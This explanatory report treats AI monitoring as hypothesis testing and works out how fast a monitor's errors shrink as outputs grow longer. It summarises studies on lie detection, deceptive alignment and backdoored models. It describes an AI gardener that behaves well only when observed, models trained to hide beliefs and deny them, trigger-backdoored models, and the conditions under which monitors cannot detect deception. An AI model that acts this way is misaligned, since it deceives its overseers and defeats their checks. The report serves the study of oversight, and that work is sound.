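# How quickly misbehaviour can be detected as an AI's output grows longer

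## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A language model is a computer program that writes text, including answers, reports, computer code, and the reasoning that leads up to them. Some of that text is wrong, some breaks rules set by the developer, and some may be deceptive. Developers therefore use monitors, which are programs or people that read the output, or signals from inside the model, and may raise an alarm. A monitor usually can't see directly whether the model is misbehaving, so it must decide based on text that would be more or less likely if the model were.

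One odd sentence is rarely enough to show that an AI is misbehaving, though a hundred pages of them usually are. How much output a monitor needs is a statistical question. The answer affects whether a developer can trust a check on a two-line reply, and whether a monitor can stop a long reply before it does harm.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, want limits that hold for every monitor, including those nobody has built yet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists such limits among its priorities. Its research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, calls for proofs of what anyone can and cannot detect about an AI system's behaviour, such as whether a model can hide messages in its output. AISI wants impossibility results as well as working methods, so that researchers can drop approaches that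 cannot succeed. One open problem in the agenda, close to the subject of this report, is how an investigator can turn a weak sign that a model is hiding messages into strong evidence without raising many false alarms. The Alignment Project's version for applicants, also titled *Information Theory and Cryptography*, comes with a fund of over £15 million.

### An output as a draw from one of two distributions

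A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and picks one according to those probabilities. This is called autoregressive generation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) frames the monitoring problem in these terms, but the unit can be a token, a step in a chain of reasoning, or a whole reply in a conversation, depending on the case.

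Let P be the probability distribution of outputs when behaviour is acceptable, and Q the distribution when there is misbehaviour. The probability of a whole output x₁, x₂, …, xₙ under P is a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The same holds for Q. Each output is a single draw from one of the two, and the monitor has to say which.

This is an idealisation, because nobody can write down P and Q for a real model, and misbehaviour takes so many forms that Q is really a large family of distributions. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on telling human prose from machine prose, Schnell (2026) similarly notes that neither human writing nor AI writing has a single distribution. The idealisation is still useful because a monitor that does not know P and Q cannot do better than one that does, so any limit on the informed monitor also applies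 to the others.

### False alarms, misses and a running example

The false alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when behaviour is acceptable. The miss rate, β, is the probability of no alarm when there is misbehaviour, and power is 1 − β. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm has α = 0 but β = 1.

Both rates here are for the whole output. This matters for a monitor that checks the output after every token, because each check is another chance to make an error. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied monitors for hallucinations, which are claims that a model has made up. Itkin estimates that for outputs of about 120 tokens, a false alarm rate of 1% per output requires a rate of about one in ten thousand per token.

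Later sections will return to the following example. A checker goes through an output sentence by sentence and marks some sentences as suspicious. It marks each sentence with probability 1% if the behaviour is acceptable and 10% if there is misbehaviour. The monitor sees only the marks, and for now the marks are independent of one another once P or Q is fixed. A monitor that checks one sentence and raises an alarm if it is marked has a false-alarm rate of α = 0.01 and a miss rate of β = 0.90.

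### Adding up the evidence

The natural measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the observed text is under Q than under P. Since both probabilities are products, the logarithm turns them into a sum:

log [Q(x) / P(x)] = Σ log [Q(xₜ | earlier tokens) / P(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

Each token adds a term that is positive if the token favours misbehaviour and negative if it favours acceptable behaviour. With natural logarithms, the terms are measured in nats.

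In the example, a marked sentence contributes log(0.10/0.01) = 2.30 nats, and an unmarked sentence contributes log(0.90/0.99), or about −0.095 nats. About 24 unmarked sentences therefore cancel one marked sentence. An output of twenty sentences with two marks scores 2.89 nats, which makes it 18 times as probable under Q as under P. An output of twenty sentences with no marks scores −1.91 nats, which makes it between six and seven times as probable under P as under Q.

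The average of this score has a name of its own. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(Q‖P) is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of Q when Q is true, and D(P‖Q) is the average in favour of P when P is true:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)]  and  D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

*Hypothesis Testing and KL Divergence* (Nowak and Bayer, 2010) shows that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value generally depends on the order in which the distributions are compared. For one sentence of the example, D(Q‖P) = 0.1 × 2.30 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.144 nats, while D(P‖Q) is 0.071. On average, evidence of misbehaviour from a misbehaving model therefore accumulates about twice as fast as evidence of good behaviour from a well-behaved one. When observations are independent, quantities like these determine the exponential rate at which errors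 shrink as the output grows longer.

Nowak and Bayer also consider observations that come from a third distribution R, rather than from P or Q. The score then drifts by an average of D(R‖P) − D(R‖Q) per observation, towards whichever of P and Q is closer to R. Suppose a subtler form of misbehaviour leads the checker to mark 3% of sentences, three times the normal rate. If the monitor is tuned to misbehaviour with a 10% marking rate, the average score per sentence is 0.03 × 2.30 − 0.97 × 0.095, or about −0.023 nats. The total score therefore tends to fall as the output grows, increasingly favouring the conclusion that nothing is wrong. It tends to rise only if the marking rate is above about 4%.

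### The smallest possible error

If acceptable and misbehaving outputs are equally common, a monitor's average error is ½(α + β). Schnell's derivation of the smallest possible average error takes a few lines.

Consider one possible output x. If the monitor raises an alarm on x, it errs whenever x came from P, and this adds ½P(x) to the average error. If it stays silent, it errs whenever x came from Q, and this adds ½Q(x). The best monitor takes the smaller of the two at every x, so its total error is

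½ Σ min{P(x), Q(x)}

The sum is the overlap between the two distributions. For any two numbers, min{a, b} = ½(a + b − |a − b|). Since P and Q each sum to one, the overlap equals 1 − ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. The subtracted term is the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV for short, and so

smallest average error = ½(1 − TV)

If TV is 0, the distributions are identical and no monitor can do better than guessing at random. If TV is 1, a perfect monitor exists because no output can occur under both P and Q. If TV is between 0 and 1, even the best monitor will sometimes be wrong.

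Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 27* present the same identity as "Le Cam's lemma" and express TV differently, as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outputs. If that set is the outputs that trigger the alarm, TV is the largest possible gap between power and false alarm rate. For one sentence of the example, the gap is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the smallest average error is 0.455, barely below the 0.5 expected from a coin flip.

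The theory needs both TV and KL divergence. TV gives the exact error for an output of a given length, but it is hard to compute for long outputs. KL divergence is easier to handle because n independent sentences have exactly n times the divergence of one.

Equal priors are convenient, but in deployment misbehaviour is usually the rarer case. The prior does not change the log-likelihood ratio, but it does change the conclusion. A mark multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by ten. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 91%, but if one output in a hundred involves misbehaviour, it gives about 9%. Schnell gives a similar example, in which a detector of AI-written essays is right 95% of the time on each kind of essay. When 1% of the essays come from an AI, only about 16% of its alarms are correct. Longer outputs can make up for a low prior. Starting from one in a hundred, just reaching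 even odds takes 4.6 nats, or about 32 sentences of misbehaviour on average at 0.144 nats per sentence.

### What more text can and cannot do

A monitor that receives one more sentence can ignore it, so every decision rule available for n sentences is still available for n + 1. The best rule therefore cannot get worse, and TV can only rise or stay the same. In the example, the smallest average error falls from 0.455 with one sentence to 0.415 with two.

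This argument does not guarantee that the error approaches zero as the text grows longer. If the checker judged only the opening sentence and copied that verdict onto every sentence after it, a thousand sentences would carry exactly as much evidence as one, and the smallest average error would stay at 0.455 at any length. Schnell notes that the error vanishes with length only under further assumptions about how the two sources differ as text accumulates. The usual assumption is independence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses it to reach the optimistic result that, if human and machine text differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.

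At the other extreme, Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, built a case in which a longer transcript does not help detection. An assistant states a personal detail to one customer while another customer's private data sit in the same system. In a clean run the detail is the customer's own, and in a leak it is the other person's. Xu drew both details from the same pool and assigned them by coin flip, so clean and leaking transcripts have exactly the same distribution, TV is 0, and no monitor can tell them apart from the transcript alone. When Xu lengthened the transcripts from 2 turns to 64, the average accuracy of the language-model monitors stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%.

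Real monitors can also miss evidence that is in the text. In another version, Xu made every leak obvious, such as a blood group where a delivery address belonged. TV is then 1, and a check written in 20 lines of code scored 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. When Xu added one sentence to the instructions for seven of them, asking whether the stated value was the right kind of thing, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A poor score is therefore a weak reason to conclude that the text contains no evidence. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes the same distinction between ideal and practical monitors for those that read a model's reasoning.

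The guarantee that extra text does no harm also applies only to the best possible test. Xu gave seven models a second run and an explicit rule for comparing it with the first. Two of the seven became worse as the transcripts grew longer, by up to 39 percentage points.

### Occurrence, evidence and harm

A longer output also has more opportunities to go wrong, however it is monitored. The simplest model of this is a constant hazard, in which each new token has the same small probability h of starting a stretch of misbehaviour if none has started already. The probability of getting through n tokens without misbehaviour is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the probability that it starts somewhere in those tokens is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. Itkin estimates h at about 0.0044 per token from labelled examples of hallucination, which the section on live monitoring describes. At that rate, the probability is 1 − 0.9956¹²⁰, or about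 41%, for an output of 120 tokens, and about 65% for 240 tokens.

The true share in Itkin's test set is somewhat lower, at 35% (943 of 2,700 outputs contain a hallucination). Variation in length probably explains part of the gap. The curve flattens as n grows, so a mixture of short and long outputs has a lower average than outputs that all run to 120 tokens. The hazard may also not be constant. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured a roughly linear rise in hallucination with relative position in the response.

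The 41% is the chance that misbehaviour occurs, whether or not a monitor detects it. Misbehaviour that starts late in an output can be hard to detect. If a hallucination begins at token 110 of 120, the monitor has at most eleven tokens of evidence about it, after 109 tokens of good text. The sentence-checker example doesn't include this difficulty, because the misbehaviour there affects every sentence from the start.

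How much harm misbehaviour does depends on when the monitor raises the alarm. A monitor that waits for the finished output has all the evidence, but by then the user may have read a false claim. The relevant measure is the detection delay, the number of tokens or steps between the start of misbehaviour and the alarm. Itkin points out that even a delay of ten tokens can be enough for a false claim to reach the reader. Schirmer and colleagues add that an early alarm also saves the computation needed to generate the rest of the output.

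*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) deals with systems that check a response while the model is still producing it, and acknowledges that users may see some harmful text before the system stops the model, if the interface shows words as they arrive. One remedy is to hold back the first tokens until the first check is complete, which causes a short delay. This protects only the opening of the response. Misbehaviour that starts three hundred tokens in will still reach the screen before the system detects it, unless the system keeps holding text back throughout the response.

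## Errors, policy violations and deception as different detection problems

How much evidence a text contains depends on the kind of misbehaviour the monitor is looking for. Anyone who knows the rules can spot some kinds in a single line. Other kinds can be detected only by looking up the facts, and some leave no trace in the text, however long it is.

### Policy violations and factual errors

A policy is a rule about what a model may write, such as a ban on instructions for making explosives. For most such rules, a reader who knows the rule can tell from the output alone whether the model broke it. Misbehaving outputs break the rule and acceptable ones don't, so no output can occur under both P and Q. TV is therefore 1 and the smallest possible error is zero, even for an output of five words. If a monitor misses a violation, the miss is due to a flaw in the monitor. Xu's obvious leaks were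 violations of this kind.

A few rules depend on something outside the text, such as whose personal detail the assistant has stated in Xu's coin-flip experiment.

Confirming a factual error nearly always requires information beyond the text itself. The sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" reads the same whether or not it is true. A monitor with a reliable reference can check the date at once. Without one, it has to rely on indirect signs, such as differences in how a model writes when it is making things up.

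Even detectors that work without a reference usually need one during training. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), a model answered news questions with and without reference evidence, and a second model compared each answer with the evidence and marked the made-up parts. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) adds theoretical support. It shows that a detector trained only on correct statements typically cannot learn to recognise false ones, but that this becomes feasible when the training data include statements labelled as false. The paper leaves open how many labelled examples are needed.

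Inspecting a model's internals cannot always replace checking its answers against the facts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a model that is wrong about an event because its training data stop too early. They would not expect a detector of statements the model knows to be false to flag this error, since the model has no knowledge that contradicts its answer.

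### Two identical reports

Deception depends on what the system believes, which is harder to look up than a fact. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. In one of their tests, they treated a model as believing an answer if it gave that answer under a neutral prompt. Smith and colleagues use a narrower term, strategic deception, for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. That excludes honest mistakes and known falsehoods that aren't intended to mislead, such as lines in a story.

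Suppose two systems each run forty safety tests on a piece of software, and both report "All forty tests passed." In fact one test failed. The first system misread the log and believes its report. The second read the log correctly and believes its report is false. Suppose also that the match is complete, so that any report x is equally probable from either system. Let P be the distribution of the honest system's reports and Q that of the lying system's. Then P(x) = Q(x) for every x, and

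D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)] = Σ P(x) log 1 = 0

If the two systems have the same output distribution at every token, D(Q‖P) and TV are both zero, and the best monitor does no better than a coin flip. Longer reports don't help, because each extra token adds zero nats to the divergence. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves more generally that if two hypotheses about a model imply the same distribution over everything an evaluator can observe, no decision rule can tell them apart, even with more data from the same test.

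A monitor that has the test log can establish that the report is false. It can't tell from the log whether the AI lied or made a mistake, because the report would be false either way.

To separate the two systems, the monitor needs a second observation, y, in addition to the report. KL divergence splits into a part for the report and a part for what y adds:

D(P(x, y)‖Q(x, y)) = D(P(x)‖Q(x)) + Σ P(x) · D(P(y | x)‖Q(y | x))

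The first term is zero here. The second is positive only if y has a different distribution for the two systems when they have written the same report. If y is a summary of the report, or another model's opinion of its tone, the second term is also zero, because y depends on the report alone.

A model's written reasoning may reveal deception that its answer does not. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a hidden belief about the user's gender and deny it. When a user asked, one of these models reasoned that it knew the user was female and should not admit it, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. An honest model with no such information could have written the same answer, so only the reasoning shows that this model lied. Reading the reasoning won't expose the lie if the model doesn't write down its reasons, and Smith and colleagues think more capable models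 may learn to lie this way.

Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it writes, could also differ between the two systems if the lying one represents its claim as false. Follow-up questions help if the two systems answer them differently. But a system that keeps up its lie may give the same answers as the honest one, which would make the second term zero again.

Checking facts can help detect deception if the lying system is wrong more often. Suppose an auditor checks one figure in each report and finds it wrong 1% of the time for an honest system and 10% of the time for a lying one. These probabilities match the sentence-checker example, so about 32 checks would again raise a 1% suspicion of lying to 50%. If the reports look the same under P and Q, unchecked reports would not change the odds, however many there were.

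An experiment on much simpler systems shows a similar pattern. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes, to simulate a developer who answers an auditor's query with the system's response to a different input. They scored the auditor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. An auditor given only the query and the reported class stayed at about 0.50, whether it trained on one query per classifier or 1,400. Also giving it the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average.

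Real lies are often easier to detect than the thought experiment suggests. Goyal and colleagues tested language models that had been told to lie about simple facts. A detector that read only the question and the reply reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model.

Such figures depend on accurate labels, and labelling a statement as a lie requires a claim about what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get it to drop the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Test sets with verified beliefs can therefore contain only lies that somebody has found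 a way to detect, and detectors may perform worse on other lies than on these test sets.

### Do token probabilities give falsehoods away?

A monitor with access to the model can also read the probability the model gave each token it chose. If models reliably gave their tokens lower probabilities when stating falsehoods, this would provide more evidence for little extra computation.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-32B. The test items were 100 ethical dilemmas from the ThoughtCrime benchmark, 300 DeceptionBench scenarios that pressure models to deceive, and 334 items from MASK, a test of honesty. Each model answered under five prompts. One was neutral, one asked for a correct and persuasive answer, and three asked for a factually incorrect answer, either stated plainly, made to look honest, or delivered with maximum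 certainty. The study averaged the probabilities of the tokens the model chose in each response, including its reasoning, and compared the result with the same model's neutral response to the same item.

The changes on ThoughtCrime went in different directions:

| Model | Average under neutral prompt | Change: plain falsehood | Change: honest-looking falsehood | Change: maximum certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
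| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.736 | −0.047 | −0.068 | −0.056 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.672 | −0.016 | −0.025 | −0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | +0.038 | +0.017 | +0.021 |

GPT-OSS-20B's average also fell on the other two benchmarks, where the honest-looking and maximum-certainty prompts changed GLM's average by at most 0.014 and Qwen's by at most 0.017. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and is not a general sign of deception. A monitor tuned on GPT-OSS-20B would treat low probabilities as suspicious, so it would rate Qwen's false answers on ThoughtCrime as slightly more trustworthy than its neutral ones.

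The design can't rule out a subtler signal, because averages over whole responses, typically hundreds or thousands of tokens long, could hide a change confined to the false sentence. The responses being compared also came from different instructions, so some of the change may come from the unusual task of producing a wrong answer.

Asad and colleagues got better results by asking each model to rate how likely its own answer was to be correct. When no prompt had asked for a falsehood, low ratings from Qwen and GLM identified deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88. Another model labelled the responses after reading the reasoning and the answer, so the AUROCs measure agreement with that model's judgement.

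The ratings failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. One version of Qwen2.5-72B rated its false answers as 87% likely to be correct on average. Its ratings and its token probabilities were both close to chance at distinguishing false answers from true ones. Asad and colleagues note that such models behave as though they believe the false answers, which makes them look more confused than deceptive.

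### Deception and confusion

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes a mathematical definition of that difference, based on a system's goals rather than single statements. Young imagines two AI gardeners, Alpha and Beta, whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha has come to think that beauty means symmetry, and openly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers a lawn of simple grasses, which takes less computation to look after. It plants native flowers when the owner is watching and replaces them with grass afterwards.

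The definition uses four variables: the human's intended goal H, the system's actual goal A, its behaviour B, and O, which is 1 when someone is evaluating the system and 0 otherwise. Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are independent. Alpha's problem is goal drift. I(H; A) is low, because its goal has little to do with the intended one, but its behaviour reflects its goal equally well whether or not anyone is watching. Beta's problem is deceptive alignment:

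I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

In words, Beta's behaviour reveals much less about its real goal when someone is watching.

Young argues that the two failures can look alike to an evaluator, who sees only behaviour under observation. The gardens illustrate this poorly, because a visiting owner would find tulips in one and native flowers in the other. However, a visit could not distinguish Beta from a gardener that really wants native plants, which is the same problem as with the identical reports. Young's remedy is to look for behaviour that changes with observation, for example through unpredictable checks. If Beta doesn't realise it is being checked, the check provides the missing second observation.

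Young acknowledges that nobody can directly measure a language model's goals, so nobody can yet calculate these quantities for one. The paper proposes an experiment with a simple simulated agent but reports no results from it. It also treats a goal as a single variable, though real goals are complex, and ignores changes over time. Mutual information requires variation, so I(A; B) is zero for a single system whose goal never changes, whether or not it deceives anyone. The definition therefore applies to a population of systems with different goals and doesn't directly provide a test for any one of them.

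### A misbehaving source or a bad passage

Beta's deception is a property of the system, not of any single observed garden. A monitor may be used to check either whether a source misbehaves or whether a particular output contains something bad.

Some misbehaviour is a property of a model's average behaviour. Goyal and colleagues studied a clear case, a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. One prediction is almost no evidence about an average, so the auditor needs many. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error of the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was large enough. By contrast, whether a reply contains bomb-making instructions depends only on that reply, even if the same model has given a thousand harmless ones.

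Whether a reply is bad and whether the system that wrote it often misbehaves are separate questions, because a system that often misbehaves may still write a harmless reply and a usually reliable one may write a bad reply. Cooney and colleagues note that one dangerous action can be hard to tell apart from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again.

This difference affects whether a longer output makes detection easier. In the sentence-checker example, 100 sentences from a well-behaved source contain one marked sentence on average, and 100 from a misbehaving source contain ten. If only one of the 100 sentences is bad, the expected number of marks is 1.09, which is almost impossible to distinguish from one. Classical theory applies to the question about the source, because it assumes that every observation comes from P or that every observation comes from Q. Under that assumption, each new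 sentence adds evidence about whether the source is misbehaving. When the misbehaviour is confined to one passage, the evidence stops growing where the passage ends, and the rest of the output mainly adds opportunities for false alarms.

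## How fast errors shrink when observations are independent

If a whole output comes from a single source, P or Q, and its sentences are independent, a good monitor's error probability falls exponentially with the length of the output. After n sentences it is roughly proportional to exp(−nE), where E is called the error exponent. With E = 0.07, for instance, each extra sentence reduces the error probability by about 7%, and about 33 extra sentences make it ten times smaller. E depends on which errors matter and on how much of the evidence in the text the monitor uses.

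### Averages that land far from their mean

In the sentence-checker example, the checker marks 1% of a well-behaved source's sentences on average. A monitor that counts marks raises a false alarm when the share of marked sentences happens to be much higher. That share is an average over sentences, so the false alarm rate is the probability that an average is far above its mean.

The law of large numbers guarantees that the probability of a large deviation goes to zero, and the central limit theorem shows that the average of many observations follows a bell curve near its mean. As *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains, neither theorem gives the speed at which that probability vanishes. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér needed better estimates than the bell curve for the total of many insurance claims. His 1938 French paper, *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (translated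 into English by Hugo Touchette in 2018), contains what mathematicians regard as the first result of large deviation theory.

The bell curve can be badly wrong far from the mean. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if the checker marks at least 5% of the sentences. For 200 sentences from a well-behaved source, the bell curve gives an alarm probability of about one in 20 million, but the exact figure is about one in 25,000.

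Cramér's theorem gives the correct exponent. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from one distribution with mean μ, and let M(t) be the mean of exp(tX). For any value a above μ, the probability that the average is at least a behaves like

exp(−n · I(a)),  where I(a) = max over t of [ta − log M(t)]

The rate function I is zero at the mean and grows as a moves away from it. "Behaves like" means that −1/n times the logarithm of the probability approaches I(a) as n grows. The theorem requires M(t) to be finite, which is always true for marks and other bounded scores. The same formula covers averages below the mean.

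Half of the proof is short, and Braca, Millefiori and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Machine Learning*, go through it. Take any t ≥ 0. If the average is at least a, then exp(t × sum) is at least exp(tna). A quantity that is never negative can exceed a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Because the draws are independent, the mean of exp(t × sum) is M(t)ⁿ, so the probability is at most

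M(t)ⁿ / exp(tna) = exp(−n[ta − log M(t)])

The best choice of t gives the bound exp(−n · I(a)), which holds at every length. Cramér proved that the exponent can't be any larger by reweighting the distribution so that the unusual value a becomes the new mean.

For marks from a well-behaved source, the rate function works out as

I(a) = a log(a/0.01) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/0.99)

This is the KL divergence between a source with marking rate a and one with a marking rate of 1%. At a = 5% it is 0.041 nats, so the false alarm rate is at most 1.6% for 100 sentences. Doubling the length squares the bound, so the rate is at most 0.026% for 200 sentences.

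### The best monitor for a fixed false alarm rate

So far the monitor has only counted marks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best monitor for any pair P and Q raises an alarm when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. With a suitable threshold, no other monitor with a false alarm rate of at most α has a lower miss rate.

The lemma shows how to choose the set of outputs that trigger an alarm. Adding an output x to the set raises the false-alarm probability by P(x) and the power by Q(x). If the false-alarm probability can be at most α, the best strategy is to add the outputs with the highest Q(x)/P(x) first, until the limit is reached. To reach α exactly, the monitor may have to decide at random whether to raise an alarm for outputs whose ratio is exactly at the threshold. In the checker example, each extra mark in an output of given length raises the log-likelihood ratio by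 the same 2.40 nats, so counting marks is the best method.

Stein's lemma, also called the Chernoff–Stein lemma, gives the exponent of this best monitor. Suppose a developer will accept a false alarm rate of up to α, whatever the length of the output. As *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) puts it in more technical terms, D(P‖Q) is then the best possible rate at which the miss rate can fall:

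smallest β ≈ exp(−n · D(P‖Q))

To see why, consider the average of log[P(x)/Q(x)] per sentence. Under P, this average settles near D(P‖Q) as the number of sentences n grows. Call an output typical if its average is within a small distance ε of that value. If a monitor raises an alarm only on outputs that are not typical, its false alarm rate goes to zero as n grows. Each typical output is less probable under Q than under P by a factor of at least exp(n(D(P‖Q) − ε)). The monitor's miss rate is the total probability of typical outputs under Q, so it is at most exp(−n(D(P‖Q) − ε)).

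No other monitor can have a better exponent. To keep its false alarm rate at or below α, a monitor must raise no alarm on a set of outputs whose probability under P is at least 1 − α. For long outputs, nearly all of that probability belongs to the typical outputs in the set, whose total probability under Q is at least about (1 − α) exp(−n(D(P‖Q) + ε)). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this technique, which turns a probability under P into a bound under Q, a "change of measure". Since α affects only the constant in front, a developer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate gets the same exponent as one who accepts 0.1%.

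For the checker, D(P‖Q) is about 0.071 nats per sentence, so the miss rate eventually becomes ten times smaller with every 32 extra sentences. A miss happens when a misbehaving source produces an output with about 1% of sentences marked instead of the usual 10%, and Cramér's theorem, applied to Q, gives this event an exponent of 0.071. This is about half the average rate at which a misbehaving source's score rises, D(Q‖P) = 0.144 nats per sentence, because the miss rate depends on these unusual outputs rather than on typical ones.

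If the developer instead fixes the miss rate and minimises false alarms, D(Q‖P) determines how fast the false alarm rate shrinks. It falls like exp(−0.144n), or tenfold for every 16 sentences.

Exact calculations show that the miss rate falls quickly as the output grows, even when the false alarm rate stays about the same. If four or more marks in 100 sentences trigger an alarm, the false alarm rate is 1.8% and the miss rate is 0.8%. If six or more marks in 200 sentences trigger it, the rates are 1.6% and 0.004%. These miss rates are well above exp(−0.071n) because an exponent describes the long-run trend, not the error at a given length, as the next section explains.

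### When both errors have to shrink

If a developer also wants false alarms to become rarer as the output grows longer, the threshold has to be set further from what a well-behaved source normally produces, so the miss rate falls more slowly.

Start with the smallest average error when P and Q are equally common, which is half the overlap Σ min{P(x), Q(x)}. For any λ between 0 and 1, the smaller of two positive numbers a and b is at most a^(1−λ) · b^λ, so the overlap is at most Σ P(x)^(1−λ) Q(x)^λ. For n independent sentences, this sum is the nth power of the sum for one sentence. The best λ gives

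smallest average error ≤ ½ exp(−nC),  where C = −min over λ of log Σ P(x)^(1−λ) Q(x)^λ

and the last sum is over the possible results for a single sentence. C is the Chernoff information. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* states the same bound in terms of total variation, as 1 − TV ≤ exp(−C). C is also the exact exponent, so no monitor can make the average error fall faster in the long run.

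In the checker example, C is about 0.026 nats per sentence, so the average error falls tenfold roughly every 90 sentences. For 100 sentences, the bound is 3.9% and the actual minimum is 1.3%. Unequal priors do not change the exponent because they only multiply the two error rates by constants.

The Chernoff information describes one compromise between false alarms and misses. Lalitha and Javidi (2020), in *On Error Exponents of Almost-Fixed-Length Channel Codes and Hypothesis Tests*, set out the full range, often called Hoeffding's trade-off. They use "tilted" distributions, which are proportional to P(x)^(1−λ) Q(x)^λ and move from P to Q as λ rises from 0 to 1. Each corresponds to a threshold whose false alarm exponent is the tilted distribution's KL divergence from P and whose miss exponent is its divergence from Q. For the checker, a tilted distribution is a marking rate between 1% and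 10%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the share of marked sentences reaches that rate.

| Share of marked sentences that triggers an alarm | False alarm exponent | Miss exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.071 |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| 3.97% | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 6% | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 0 |

The top row is the limit that Stein's lemma describes. If the threshold is just above 1% and moves closer to 1% as the output grows, the false alarm rate stays fixed and the miss rate falls as fast as possible. The bottom row is the same limit with the two types of error swapped. At a threshold of 3.97%, the two exponents are equal, and their common value is the Chernoff information. In *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory*, Blahut expressed the trade-off as a function e(r), the largest achievable exponent for one error when the other has exponent r.

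The table helps in choosing a threshold for a monitor that reads many outputs. Raising the threshold from 4% to 6% more than doubles the false alarm exponent but cuts the miss exponent by about 60%. Some trade-off like this is unavoidable for a monitor that reads a fixed amount of text, but a monitor that can decide when to stop reading can largely avoid it, as the section on live monitoring shows.

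### Scores that lose evidence

Real monitors reduce a text to something simpler, such as a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and compare that with a threshold instead of calculating the text's log-likelihood ratio. This reduction can lower the exponents but never raise them.

This follows from the same split of KL divergence as in the example of the two identical reports. The monitor computes the score from the text, so the text's divergence equals the score's divergence plus a term for the evidence that remains in the text once the score is known. That term can't be negative, so the score's divergence is at most the text's, which is the data-processing inequality. The two are equal only if texts with the same score always have the same likelihood ratio. The score's Chernoff information can't exceed the text's either, because any monitor that uses the score also uses the text.

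Suppose a monitor divides the checker's results into blocks of ten sentences and records only whether each block contains a mark, so that a block with one mark looks the same as a block with four. The miss exponent for a fixed false alarm rate falls slightly, from 0.071 to 0.068 nats per sentence. The false alarm exponent for a fixed miss rate falls much more, from 0.144 to 0.092, and the Chernoff information falls from 0.026 to 0.021. The loss is uneven because well-behaved sources rarely produce two marks in a block, so the monitor has mainly discarded the strongest evidence of misbehaviour.

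Cramér's theorem also gives the error exponents for scores that are not likelihood ratios. Braca and colleagues considered a monitor that scores each observation with a neural network and compares the average score with a threshold. A trained network is a fixed function, so independent observations produce independent scores. If the threshold lies between the average scores under P and Q, both error rates fall exponentially. The rate function of the scores under P gives the false alarm exponent, and the one under Q gives the miss exponent. If the threshold is outside that range, one error rate approaches 100%. As the training set grows, the exponents approach those of the likelihood ratio.

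Diao, Banerjee and Tarokh (2024), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Score-based Hypothesis Testing*, reached the same conclusion for models whose exact probabilities are too hard to compute. Their test uses only how the log-probability changes from point to point. They point out that by the Neyman–Pearson lemma it cannot outperform the likelihood ratio test, but both of its error probabilities still shrink exponentially as observations accumulate. For data that follow a bell curve, they found that the exponent, which sets how fast the errors shrink, grows with the square of the threshold's distance from the mean.

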